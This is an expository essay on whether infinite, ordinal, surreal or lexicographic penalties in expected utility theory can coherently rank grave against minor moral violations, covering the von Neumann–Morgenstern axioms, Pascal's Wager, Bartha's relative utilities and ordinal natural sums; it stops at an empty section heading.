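# Infinite, Ordinal and Infinitesimal Penalties in Expected Utility Theory: Can They Rank Rule-Breaking Coherently?

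## Expected utility and the idea of a rule that outranks others

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. It assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and recommends the act with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Its first users applied it mostly to gambles over money, and philosophers have since applied it to ethics, where the outcomes include harm to other people. One old conviction in ethics is that some rules matter so much that no number of lesser breaches could be as bad as breaking one of them once. On this view, killing an innocent person is worse than giving any number of people a mild headache.

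Ordinary numbers express this conviction badly, so theorists have tried other penalties. The simplest is minus infinity. Others use ordinal numbers, which continue counting past all the finite ones, lists of numbers compared entry by entry, like words in alphabetical order, or number systems with infinitesimals, which are positive quantities smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n. Whether any of these penalties ranks acts coherently depends on which axioms a ranking must satisfy.

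### Lotteries and utilities

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, the probabilities adding up to 1. An act with uncertain results counts as a lottery. If lottery L leads to outcomes O₁, …, Oₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and u is the utility function, then its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ).

A medical case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, with numbers from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, illustrates how to calculate expected utility. Jill is treating John for a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a complete cure is worth 100, relief without a cure 90, and John's death −100, then B and C each have an expected utility of ½ × 100 + ½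 × (−100) = 0, and A has 90. Jill ought to prescribe A, even though she knows that either B or C would work better.

Suppose instead that B kills with probability p and cures otherwise. Its expected utility is 100 − 200p, which is more than 90 whenever p is below 5%. So on these numbers Jill ought to run a 4% risk of killing John to clear up a rash. A heavier penalty for death reduces the risk she should accept, but with any finite penalty there is still some level of risk she should take. If death has a utility of minus one million, she should take the risk when it is below about 1 in 100,000.

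The calculation needs utilities whose sizes mean something. On a merely ordinal utility scale only the order of the numbers has meaning, and averages are then worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has a neat demonstration. An even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats an even chance of 0 and 5, at 2.5. Relabel the 5 as 10. The order of the four outcomes is the same as before, yet the second average is now 5 and the verdict has flipped. (Ordinal utility, despite the name, has nothing to do with the ordinal numbers.)

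Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, proposed a way to give utilities meaningful sizes, based on people's attitudes to lotteries. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and you find a holiday in Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 3/4. If the scale runs from 1 to 5 instead, Bangkok is 4.

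### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s exactly which rankings of lotteries fit such a scale. In the notation used here, A ≽ B means "A is at least as good as B", A ≻ B means "A is better than B", and A ~ B means "A and B are equally good". The lottery pA + (1 − p)C leads to A with probability p and to C otherwise. A, B and C may be outcomes or lotteries.

- Completeness: any two lotteries are comparable. For all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
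- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. For all A, B and C and every p with 0 < p ≤ 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.
- Continuity, also known as the Archimedean axiom: if A is better than B and B better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. If A ≻ B ≻ C, there is a p strictly between 0 and 1 such that pA + (1 − p)C ~ B.

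The theorem covers lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. A ranking of these lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). The function is unique except for its unit and zero point, so au + b represents the same ranking as u for any a > 0 and any b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to temperature, since one converts Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. Because every utility is a real number, no outcome can be infinitely good or infinitely bad.

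The proof starts with the best and worst outcomes. For any outcome in between, continuity guarantees a probability p such that a lottery giving the best outcome with probability p, and the worst otherwise, is exactly as good as that outcome. This p is the outcome's utility. Independence then allows each prize in a lottery to be replaced by its equivalent best-or-worst gamble, which reduces the whole lottery to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Lotteries with a higher overall chance of the best outcome are better.

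Consider someone who would accept no risk of a death, however small, to spare a person a headache. The best outcome is that nobody suffers, the worst is the death, and the headache lies between. A gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise is worse than the headache for every p below 1, and better at p = 1. No probability makes the two equal, so the headache can't be assigned a utility this way. This person may still satisfy the other three axioms.

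The case for keeping an axiom is strongest for transitivity. Someone who ranks B at least as high as A, C at least as high as B, and yet A above C should be willing to trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a little money for A, ending up with A again but less money. Completeness is more open to doubt, because it is far from obvious that everyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty.

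In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais gave a famous counterexample to independence. One of a hundred tickets is drawn at random. The first option pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn. The second pays nothing on one ticket, $2,500 on 33 and $2,400 on the remaining 66. Many people choose the first option. If the payment on those 66 tickets is cut to zero in both options, many people switch to the second, and they don't feel foolish for doing so. Independence forbids the switch because both options pay the same on those 66 tickets, before and after the change.

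Continuity, the axiom that matters most here, draws the most direct moral objections. Many people would refuse to accept any chance of death, however small, in return for $10. Yet the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small chance of death, so their refusal probably doesn't describe how they live. It might still be sound as a moral principle, since people may take risks with their own lives that they have no right to take with someone else's.

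### Lexical priority

One moral rule has lexical priority over another when a single violation of the first is worse than any finite number of violations of the second. Smith (2025) uses a similar definition in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. "Lexical" refers to dictionary order, in which every word beginning with A precedes every word beginning with B, whatever the later letters are.

Immanuel Kant is the usual first example. The French writer Benjamin Constant had complained that a strict duty of truthfulness would forbid lying even to a murderer who asks whether his victim is hiding in your house. In *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), Kant accepted this conclusion, calling truthfulness in any statement one cannot avoid making "a sacred unconditional command of reason", however great the harm that follows. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem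 of Risk*, attributes the same view of promises to Kant and also cites Elizabeth Anscombe's position that it is always wrong knowingly to punish someone for a crime he did not commit. Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, recommended that philosophers drop the concepts of moral obligation and moral duty altogether, if psychologically possible, so her position did not rest on a theory of duty.

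John Henry Newman went further than either. In 1850 he wrote that the Catholic Church holds it better for the sun and moon to fall and for many millions to starve in agony than for one soul to commit one venial (lesser) sin, such as stealing a farthing. Mills (2020), though an admirer, wishes in *It is Better for Sun and Moon to Drop from Heaven* that the claim were untrue. The claim does show that rank differs from size, because the theft of a farthing is tiny and Newman still ranks it as worse than any amount of earthly suffering.

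Smith notes that John Rawls coined the term for one way of reconciling competing principles of justice. In Rawls's theory, the equal basic liberties come first, and under reasonably favourable social conditions no gain in wealth can justify giving them up.

One can hold a view of this kind without believing in absolute duties. On the standard reading, John Stuart Mill thought intellectual pleasures better than any quantity of merely sensory ones, and Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser music could make up for the loss of Mozart's. Huemer counts both as lexical views, although they concern good things rather than rule-breaking.

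Lexical priority is also weaker than absolute prohibition. An absolute ban on killing forbids killing one person even to prevent five killings. Giving deaths lexical priority over headaches doesn't settle that case, because it allows trade-offs between deaths and rules out only trading deaths against headaches.

### One death and n headaches

The running example, which most of the literature also uses, compares an act that causes one death, the grave violation, with an act that causes n mild headaches, each a minor violation suffered by a different person. Judith Jarvis Thomson called it obviously true that the death is worse for every n, while Alastair Norcross has argued at length that this is false. If Thomson is right, can a large enough penalty express her view?

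Let each headache have the same disutility h > 0 and the death have disutility D > 0, both real numbers. The act that causes n headaches has utility −nh, and the act that causes the death has utility −D, so the headaches are worse once n is greater than D/h. If h = 1 and D = 1,000,000, then 1,000,001 headaches are worse than the death. Multiplying D by a thousand raises the threshold to a billion headaches but does not remove it. This is because real numbers have the Archimedean property: for any two positive numbers, enough copies of the smaller add up to more than the larger. For this reason, lexical views are also called "non-Archimedean".

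The argument assumes that D is a real number and that h is constant, but only the first assumption comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Their axioms don't imply that two headaches are twice as bad as one. A theorist could therefore keep real numbers and let each further headache count for less than the last, so that the total never reaches D, though Smith objects that this values different people's wellbeing differently. Anyone who wants every headache to count the same must either give D a value that isn't a real number or stop assigning a single number to each outcome.

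A successful scheme must rank the death below n headaches for every finite n. Real numbers can do this if only the order matters and the gaps between utilities need no meaning. For example, n headaches can have utility −n/(n + 1) and the death −1. Ranking risky choices is harder. A one-in-five chance of causing a death should rank below a one-in-a-hundred chance, and the scheme must determine whether a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend is acceptable when it might kill someone on the way. It must also add violations up, so that two deaths are worse than one, and a death with a headache is worse than a death alone. It should do all this while keeping as many of the four axioms as it can. Any scheme that keeps all four has real-valued utilities, so the D/h argument applies to it unless h is allowed to shrink.

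### Can breaking a rule have a value?

Using expected utility to rank rule-breaking assumes that breaking a rule can be given a value. Some deontologists, who hold that not all duties derive from the goodness of results, reject this assumption. Smith openly accepts it. In a decision-theoretic model, if we must inflict any number of headaches rather than cause a death, that is because the death is in some sense worse. A deontologist may reply that enough headaches would be worse in total than a death, and that killing to prevent them is still wrong.

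Kant's essay fits this reply better than it fits any penalty. Kant separates doing harm from doing wrong. If a truthful answer leads the murderer to his victim, the harm is an accident, whereas a lie wrongs humanity in general by weakening the trust on which contracts rest. Kant does not weigh the two against each other, and he regards anyone who asks for time to consider possible exceptions as already a potential liar.

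The standard answer is that utility need not mean goodness. It can represent the strength of the reasons for bringing an outcome about, and the description of an outcome can include who did what to whom. One can then rank every outcome in which the agent has killed an innocent person below every outcome in which the agent merely let people die. Philosophers call this "consequentializing". It reproduces the deontologist's verdicts without claiming to give the deontologist's reasons. Coherence depends only on the verdicts, because if they satisfy the axioms, a utility function for them exists regardless of how it is interpreted.

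Sven Ove Hansson and Sergio Tenenbaum, among others, doubt that any approach based on expected utility will work, and one reason for such doubt remains despite this answer. In expected utility theory, the utility of an outcome cannot depend on how probable it was or on what else might have happened. Suppose a driver recklessly endangers a pedestrian, who by luck is unhurt. A deontologist may say that the driver still wronged the pedestrian, so the act was worse, even in hindsight, than one that was safe from the start. Writing the recklessness into the outcome, as "unhurt, after a one-in-ten risk of death", does not solve the problem. The theorem needs lotteries that lead to any given outcome with any probability, including certainty, and an act that is certain to leave the pedestrian unhurt does not expose anyone to a one-in-ten risk of death. For a deontologist who judges acts in this way,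 the problem arises before any penalty is chosen, so using a larger number or a different kind of number for D does not remove it.

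## Minus infinity as the penalty

The simplest way to stop headaches from ever outweighing a death is to give the death a utility of −∞. The total utility of n headaches, −nh, is finite however large n is, so it is always greater than −∞. Smith argues that if each headache counts the same, this is the only option within standard expected utility theory.

### Arithmetic with infinity

The proposal replaces the real numbers with the extended real numbers, which have two additional members, ∞ and −∞. Every real number lies between them. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, gives the usual rules:

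- Infinity plus a finite number is infinity. For every real x, x + ∞ = ∞, and likewise x + (−∞) = −∞.
- A positive number times infinity is infinity. If p > 0, then p × ∞ = ∞ and p × (−∞) = −∞, even if p is a tiny probability.
- Infinity plus itself is infinity: ∞ + ∞ = ∞ and (−∞) + (−∞) = −∞.
- Zero times infinity is zero, so an act with no chance of causing a death escapes the penalty.
- Infinity minus infinity is undefined.

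The last rule is a problem only if other outcomes are infinitely good. Suppose a surgeon counts saving a life as ∞ and causing a death as −∞. An operation that might do either has no expected utility, so the surgeon can't compare it with anything, and completeness fails. If −∞ is the only infinite utility, every act has an expected utility, and both completeness and transitivity hold.

### Three drugs and two deaths

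Smith describes a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs would each cure the disease but might cause a fatal reaction, with probabilities of 1 in 5, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 million. The drugs are otherwise alike, so the doctor clearly ought to give the safest one.

Let a cure have the finite utility c. The riskiest drug then has an expected utility of 0.8c + 0.2 × (−∞) = −∞, and the 1% drug has an expected utility of 0.99c + 0.01 × (−∞) = −∞. The expected utility is also −∞ for the safest drug, and for withholding all three drugs, which is certain to kill the patient.

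Expected utility theory selects whichever option scores highest, however low that score is. Here all four options tie for highest, so the doctor may choose any of them. Smith calls this the problem of permissiveness and credits the point to Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2017). Lee-Stronach thinks better tools from decision theory can let lexical priority avoid such problems. For instance, lists of utilities with deaths in first place rank the safest drug highest.

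Minus infinity also fails when violations are added up. Two deaths have a utility of (−∞) + (−∞) = −∞, the same as one death, so someone who must choose between causing one death and causing a million may choose either. Smith points out that once a single death has a utility of −∞, nothing can be worse.

### The axioms it breaks

A penalty of minus infinity violates continuity, since every gamble with some chance of a death scores −∞, so none can be exactly as good as a headache. This isn't much of an objection by itself, because anyone who would refuse any risk of a death to prevent a headache already violates continuity.

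The failure of independence is more serious, because nothing in the idea of lexical priority calls for it. Let G be a death. Take any A and B with finite utilities and A ≻ B, and mix each with G, using any p strictly between 0 and 1:

EU(pA + (1 − p)G) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)(−∞) = −∞

EU(pB + (1 − p)G) = p·u(B) + (1 − p)(−∞) = −∞

The mixtures tie, so pB + (1 − p)G is at least as good as pA + (1 − p)G. Independence would then imply that B is at least as good as A, which is false.

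The proof works however small the chance of G is. If a day with no headaches and a day with ten thousand headaches each carry the same one-in-a-billion chance of a death, the two days are ranked as equally good. A believer in lexical priority wants preventing deaths to take precedence over preventing headaches when the two aims conflict. Here they don't conflict, since the chance of death is the same on both days, yet the headaches still make no difference to the ranking.

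The tie between the drugs violates independence. The 1% drug gives the same chances of cure and death as a lottery with a 95% chance of a safe cure and a 5% chance of the 20% drug, because 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The safe cure is better than the 20% drug, even with death at −∞. So by independence, the lottery must also be better than the 20% drug, and therefore so must the 1% drug.

Losing these axioms also undermines the calculation that produced the ties. Bartha takes this point from Edward McClennen, who raised it against infinite rewards. The usual reason for maximising expected utility is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which assumes independence and continuity. If a ranking violates both, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the option with the highest expected utility is best. A defender of −∞ therefore needs another reason to multiply utilities by probabilities.

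### Hájek's argument about Pascal's Wager

The best-known use of infinite utility concerns a reward. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to try to believe in God, because the possible reward is infinite. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, reconstructs the argument from three premises:

1. Rationality requires you to give God's existence a positive probability, p.
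2. If God exists and you wager for God, your utility is ∞. Every other combination has a finite utility: f₁ if you wager against a God who exists, f₂ if you wager for a God who doesn't, and f₃ if you wager against and there is no God.
3. Rationality requires you to perform the act with the highest expected utility, when there is one.

"Wagering for God" means adopting a way of life that fosters belief. Its expected utility is p × ∞ + (1 − p)f₂ = ∞, while wagering against God has the finite expected utility pf₁ + (1 − p)f₃. Pascal concludes that you must wager for God.

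Hájek grants all three premises but denies that the conclusion follows. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this plan has the same expected utility as wagering for God outright. So does wagering for God only if your lottery ticket wins next week. Decision theorists call such plans mixed strategies. Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff had made the basic point earlier, and Hájek takes it further. Whatever you do now, there is some chance that you will end up wagering for God. Every act therefore has infinite expected utility, and Pascal's reasoning gives no grounds for choosing one over another. Hájek takes this to refute any use of ∞ in decision theory.

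The argument has a negative counterpart for penalties:

1. Every available act has a positive probability of leading to a grave violation.
2. A grave violation has a utility of −∞, and every other outcome has a finite utility.
3. An act is permissible if no available act has a higher expected utility.

An act that leads to a grave violation with probability q > 0 has an expected utility of q × (−∞) plus a finite term, which is −∞. If every available act carries some such risk, none does better than any other, so all of them are permissible, including shooting someone, which the penalty was meant to rule out.

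The negative version depends more heavily on its first premise. In Pascal's case, a coin toss between the two wagers scores as high as the better one, whereas with a penalty, a coin toss between a harmless act and a deadly one scores as low as the deadly one. If any available act has no chance of causing a death, the agent must choose such an act over every riskier one, however many headaches result. If every act has some chance of causing a death, however small, they all score the same and the theory permits any of them.

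Hájek argues that the probability of causing a death is never exactly zero by appealing to regularity, the principle that a rational person gives probability zero only to contradictions. Causing a death by reading in bed is absurdly unlikely, but it isn't contradictory. Someone who rejects regularity can still accept the premise for ordinary choices, since nearly everything people do has some remote chance of killing someone.

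George Schlesinger proposed that when expected utilities in the Wager are infinite, ties should be broken by choosing the act with the best chance of the prize. For penalties, the equivalent rule is to choose the act with the lowest chance of a grave violation, which selects the safest drug. Hájek finds Schlesinger's principle plausible but notes that Pascal never used it, and Bartha considers it ad hoc unless it follows from a systematic account of preferences. For penalties it is also incomplete, because it can't distinguish one certain death from two.

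Monton (2011), in *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager*, defends Pascal differently, finding nothing technically wrong with mixed strategies but arguing that rationality requires people to apply them in a way that leaves the Wager with its full force. This does little to help a defender of −∞, because the three drugs tie even without mixed strategies.

Hájek also considers replacing ∞ with a quantity that shrinks when multiplied by a probability below 1, such as the surreal number ω, half of which is less than ω. The theological objection is that Pascal thought nothing could be better than salvation, whereas ω + 1 is greater than ω. This objection doesn't apply to penalties, because anyone who thinks two deaths should count as worse than one should want a penalty that can grow.

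### Bartha's ratios

Bartha keeps ∞ but uses it only for ratios of utilities. When all utilities are finite, the utility of A relative to B, measured from a base-point Z that is no better than either, is

U(A, B; Z) = [u(A) − u(Z)] / [u(B) − u(Z)].

This is the distance from Z to A, as a fraction of the distance from Z to B.

For rankings that break continuity, Bartha defines the ratio through gambles that give B with probability k and Z otherwise. If A is worse than B, the ratio U(A, B; Z) is the value of k at which the gambles switch from worse than A to better than A as k rises from 0 to 1. There is always such a value, even if no gamble is exactly as good as A. If A is better than B, the ratio is 1 divided by U(B, A; Z), with 1/0 counting as ∞, and if they are equally good it is 1. This defines "infinitely better" in terms of preferences. A is infinitely better than B, measured from Z,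 if any chance of A, with Z otherwise, is at least as good as B for certain.

Bartha proves that such ratios exist for every ranking that satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence and that treats a gamble over gambles as equivalent to the single gamble with the same overall chances. The relative utility of a gamble is then the probability-weighted average of the relative utilities of its outcomes. One can therefore still maximise an average, measured relative to the best possible outcome, while giving up only the continuity axiom. In Pascal's Wager, salvation has relative utility 1 and every other outcome has 0. Wagering for God then has relative utility p and the coin toss has p/2, so they no longer tie.

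For the drugs, the patient's death is the base-point and a cure is the best outcome, so death gets 0 and a cure gets 1.

| Option | Chance of death | Expected utility, death at −∞ | Expected utility relative to a cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 1 | −∞ | 0 |
| Riskiest drug | 0.2 | −∞ | 0.8 |
| Middle drug | 0.01 | −∞ | 0.99 |
| Safest drug | 0.00000001 | −∞ | 0.99999999 |

The method can also distinguish one death from two. If two deaths are the base-point and are twice as bad as one, then one death is as good as an even chance of two deaths or none, so its value is ½. A headache has a value of 1, the same as no headache, because any gamble that risks a death is worse than the headache. This preserves lexical priority and its strictness about risk, since a gamble with a value of 0.99999999 still ranks below a headache.

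The drawback is that the calculation ignores smaller differences between outcomes. In Bartha's example, a highwayman is robbing a man named Alex. If the thief is vicious, co-operating leads to a quick murder, while fleeing leads to a brutal murder if the thief is also fit and to escape if he is not. If any murder has a utility of −∞, both choices have an expected utility of −∞. When utilities are instead measured from the brutal murder and relative to escape, fleeing is at least as good in every case and better if the thief is vicious but slow, so Alex should run. But this method assigns 0 to both kinds of murder and 1 to escaping, being beaten and being robbed unharmed.

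Bartha breaks ties by discarding any option that another one dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. He then moves the base-point up to the worst outcome still possible and calculates again. This doesn't always work for penalties. Suppose two drugs would kill the same 1% of patients. One gives a headache to a tenth of the survivors, and the other gives a headache to the remaining nine tenths. Both score 0.99, neither dominates, and death is still possible under both, so the base-point stays where it is and the tie remains. But Independence requires the drug that causes fewer headaches to be better. The ranking is coherent, but the procedure fails to find its top option. Bartha acknowledges that maximising relative utility is in general only a necessary condition for being the best option.

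The difficulty grows with more than two ranks of wrongdoing. Bartha suggests that someone might regard both fraud and murder as intolerable but murder as infinitely worse. When murder is the baseline, massive fraud and doing nothing wrong both score 1. Bartha raises a similar worry about a series of ever-worse hells, since every higher level, including paradise, looks about equally attractive from the lowest. Bartha concedes that the method seems to work best when the infinite jumps go upwards, whereas penalties go down.

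## Ordinal numbers as penalties

If each death carries a penalty of −∞, a million deaths score the same as one. Ordinal numbers avoid this because some infinite ordinals are larger than others. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the whole numbers and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, up to ω + ω and beyond. A theorist could assign a penalty of 1 to a headache and ω to a death. Any finite number of headaches then carries a smaller penalty than one death, and two deaths carry a larger penalty than one. There are no negative ordinals, so the penalties have to be positive numbers, with lower totals being better.

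### Ordinal utility and ordinal numbers

Ordinal utilities only rank options, so averaging them is meaningless. According to a basic theorem given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, completeness and transitivity are the only conditions a ranking of finitely many options must meet to have an ordinal utility function.

Ordinal numbers are positions in a well-ordered sequence, one where every non-empty set of members has a first member. Unlike ordinal utilities, they have an arithmetic, in which ω + 2 is exactly two steps after ω.

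Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, describes a robotic surgeon that learns from numerical rewards. It could perform any of an endless series of bad procedures, each significantly worse than the one before but all significantly better than killing the patient. If "significantly" means by at least some fixed amount, real-valued penalties cannot fit this pattern, because the real numbers have the Archimedean property. Ordinals can fit it, with penalties of 1, 2, 3 and so on for the procedures and a penalty of ω for killing the patient.

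Alexander also shows how replacing ω with a large finite number can go wrong. A red button gives a reward of 1 at every press. A blue button gives ω on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and nothing on the others. If a designer replaces ω with 1,000,000, the blue button stops being worthwhile after press 1,048,576, because the next reward is another 1,048,576 presses away and the red button would give more over that many presses. With a reward of ω, the wait is always worthwhile.

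### Headaches before and after a death

The ordinary sum of two ordinals, α + β, means counting α steps and then β more. The ordinal ω describes an endless queue with a first person, a second, a third and so on. If someone joins at the front, everyone else moves back one place and the queue has the same shape as before, so 1 + ω = ω. If someone instead joins behind the entire queue, that person has infinitely many people ahead but nobody immediately in front. No one in the original queue was in that position, so ω + 1 is larger than ω.

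Suppose someone causes a headache on Monday and a death on Tuesday. The total is 1 + ω = ω, the same as for the death alone. If the death comes on Monday and the headache on Tuesday, the total is ω + 1, which is worse, although the violations are the same. A million headaches before a death would also add nothing, so anyone set on killing could cause as many as they liked beforehand without raising the total. In general, headaches raise the total only if they come after the last death. Five headaches between two deaths, for example, add nothing, because 5 + ω = ω and so ω + 5 + ω = ω + ω.

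Writing each new violation on the left of the running total doesn't help, because headaches before the first death then count and all later ones vanish. Either way, timing affects the ranking for reasons unrelated to lexical priority. This resembles the failure of independence with −∞, where adding the same risk of death to two unequal options made them tie. When new violations are written on the right, a clean record is better than a record with one headache, but adding a later death to both makes them equal.

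Multiplication has the same asymmetry. The product ω·2 means two copies of ω, one after the other, which is ω + ω, while 2·ω means ω copies of 2. An endless queue of couples is still an endless queue, so 2·ω = ω. A rule to "count every death double" would therefore double the penalty or leave it unchanged, depending on which side of ω the 2 goes. Weights on the left also don't add up properly, since (1 + 1)·ω = ω but 1·ω + 1·ω = ω·2. An average needs weights that add up, because if an act can cause the same death in two ways, the weight of that death should be the sum of the two chances.

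Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, conclude that this dependence on order makes ordinal arithmetic "singularly unfit for decision theory". They also write that ordinal arithmetic lacks absorption, the property that adding a smaller number to an infinite one leaves the infinite number unchanged. This is only partly right, because ω does absorb a finite number added on its left (1 + ω = ω).

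### The natural sum

The mathematician Gerhard Hessenberg introduced a different kind of addition in 1906, called the natural sum and written #. Any record of a deaths and b headaches can be written as ω·a + b, where a and b are whole numbers. The natural sum adds the deaths and the headaches separately:

(ω·a + b) # (ω·c + d) = ω·(a + c) + (b + d).

So 1 # ω and ω # 1 both equal ω + 1, and the order of the violations no longer matters.

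| Violations, in order | Ordinary sum | Natural sum | Pair (deaths, headaches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 headaches | 5 | 5 | (0, 5) |
| 1 death | ω | ω | (1, 0) |
| 5 headaches, 1 death | ω | ω + 5 | (1, 5) |
| 1 death, 5 headaches | ω + 5 | ω + 5 | (1, 5) |
| 1 death, 5 headaches, 1 death | ω·2 | ω·2 + 5 | (2, 5) |

*Generalized sums of linear orders* (Díaz Ramos, Ervin and Shelah, 2025) describes several alternatives to the natural sum that are also commutative (the order of the terms makes no difference). The "min sum" returns the larger of two ordinals unless both have the same infinite part, in which case it keeps that part and adds the finite parts. Under this sum, the penalty for a death and a headache together is ω, so the headache adds nothing. The "lcm sum" adds up the headaches but takes the larger of the two numbers of deaths, so two separate deaths carry no greater penalty than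 one. Both sums are also associative (the grouping makes no difference), but they are unsuitable for penalties because an additional harm can leave the total unchanged. Díaz Ramos and colleagues describe the natural sum as the only way to combine two ordinals with no absorption.

A theorist who wants every violation to count needs a strictly increasing sum, one whose total rises whenever either term does. Lipparini (2025), in *Monotone infinitary operations on ordinals (extended version)*, proves that the natural sum is the smallest such sum, meaning that any other gives totals at least as high. Toulmin first showed this result. Hessenberg called his sum "natural" partly because the total and one of the terms determine the other term. The ordinary sum lacks this property, because if the total and the second term are both ω, the first term could be any whole number.

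With the natural sum, the ordinals ω·a + b behave exactly like pairs (a, b) compared lexicographically, deaths first and headaches only to break ties. Addition matches, since both systems add deaths to deaths and headaches to headaches. So does the order. If a is less than c, then

ω·a + b < ω·a + ω = ω·(a + 1) ≤ ω·c ≤ ω·c + d,

so the record with fewer deaths is better, however large b is. If a equals c, the record with fewer headaches is better. The resulting ranking of finite records is complete and transitive, and it gives deaths lexical priority over headaches.

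The match extends to more ranks of wrongdoing. If a broken leg ranks between a headache and a death, the penalties can be 1 for a headache, ω for a broken leg and ω² for a death. A record with *a* deaths, *b* broken legs and *c* headaches then has the total penalty ω²·a + ω·b + c, which corresponds to the triple (a, b, c). Lipparini notes that the ordinals below ω^ω, with the natural sum and a matching natural product, behave exactly like polynomials with whole-number coefficients, so the ordinals can handle any finite number of ranks. Inconveniently, the theorist can't add broken legs and keep headaches at 1 without raising the penalty for a death from ω to ω², because no ordinal lies above all the whole numbers and below ω.

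### No half of ω

The natural sum solves the problem of order but doesn't help with risk. Expected utility requires multiplying the penalty for a death by its probability, and the ordinals contain no fractions of ω. For example, no ordinal x is half of ω, because x + x never equals ω. If x is finite, x + x is finite too. If x is infinite, it is at least ω, so x + x is at least ω·2, which is greater than ω.

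The same argument shows that a 30% chance of a death can't have an ordinal penalty. Ten such chances should together have the same penalty as three certain deaths, ω·3, since three is the expected number of deaths. But the total is finite if each chance has a finite penalty, and at least ω·10 if each has an infinite one. A 30% chance of a headache has no ordinal penalty either, because ten of them should total 3, and no whole number multiplied by ten equals 3. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) attributes the problem to ordinals being a generalisation of the natural numbers, which leaves them without too much of the structure of the reals.

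Another problem is that there are no negative ordinals. Someone who cures a headache should presumably get credit for it, but there is no −1 to represent that credit. There is also no ω − 1 to represent a death with a small compensating benefit, since every ordinal below ω is finite.

A theorist can avoid fractions by choosing a smaller unit, as long as the set of options is finite and their probabilities are ratios of whole numbers. In Smith's example, the three drugs have a 1 in 5, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient. If a one-in-100-million chance of a death carries a penalty of ω, the drugs' penalties are ω·20,000,000, ω·1,000,000 and ω, and the safest drug ranks best. But adding an option with a one-in-a-billion chance would require a smaller unit, and every existing penalty would have to change.

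No fixed unit can work for all risks. Suppose a series of otherwise identical acts carry a ½ chance of a death, then ¼, then ⅛ and so on. Each act is better than the one before, so the penalties would have to keep falling forever. No sequence of ordinals can do this, because every non-empty set of ordinals has a least member. Ordinals therefore can't rank these acts, even as labels that are never added or averaged. Treating ordinals as benefits doesn't help, because acts with a ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on chance of a death get worse forever, and their benefits would have to keep falling. Alexander passes over discrete number systems such as the ordinals on the grounds that reinforcement learning clearly calls for a continuous one, but the series of shrinking risks gives a more specific reason to reject the ordinals.

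Ordinals are useful in computer science because they can't fall forever. One can prove that a program stops by assigning each of its states an ordinal that falls as the program runs. *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2023) extends this method to programs that make random choices. One example is a game in which Hercules cuts heads off a Hydra, which may gamble repeatedly before growing new heads. Each gamble is equally likely to kill the Hydra or quadruple its capacity for regrowth. Even when the Hydra starts as a single line of length 2, no finite limit on the expected length of the game holds for every way the Hydra might play, so the starting state can't be assigned a finite number. The ordinal ω is enough for this simple Hydra, but more elaborate ones can need far larger ordinals.

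They rank a state above every state it can reach with positive probability, however small, so a state that leads to one of rank ω with probability p ranks above ω whatever the size of p. This suits their purpose because they use a separate real-valued function to track expected running time. The rule would fail for penalties. The lowest rank above ω is ω + 1, so all three drugs would get that rank, and so would letting the patient die untreated, which is the same tie that −∞ produced.

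### Adding the missing numbers

The surreal numbers, devised by the mathematician John Conway, include all the ordinals and all the real numbers, as well as numbers the ordinals lack, such as −ω, ω − 1 and 0.3ω. As *On Conway's Numbers and Games, the Von Neumann Universe* (2025) explains, surreal addition of ordinals gives their natural sum, so the totals for finite records of violations stay the same and don't depend on order. Chen and Rubio point out that pω is less than ω for every probability p below 1. If a death is assigned −ω, a 1-in-100 chance of killing therefore contributes −0.01ω and a 1-in-5 chance contributes −0.2ω, so the safer drug ranks higher.

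The pairs are a simpler way to represent risks. Ordinals allow only whole numbers of deaths and headaches, but the entries in a pair can be any real numbers. A 30% chance of a death is then (0.3, 0), and the series of ever-smaller risks is (½, 0), (¼, 0), (⅛, 0) and so on, which can decrease without end. Ordinals with the natural sum are enough to rank finite records of violations when the outcomes are certain, but ranking risks requires a richer system, such as the surreals or pairs of real numbers.

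## Lists of utilities compared in order of priority

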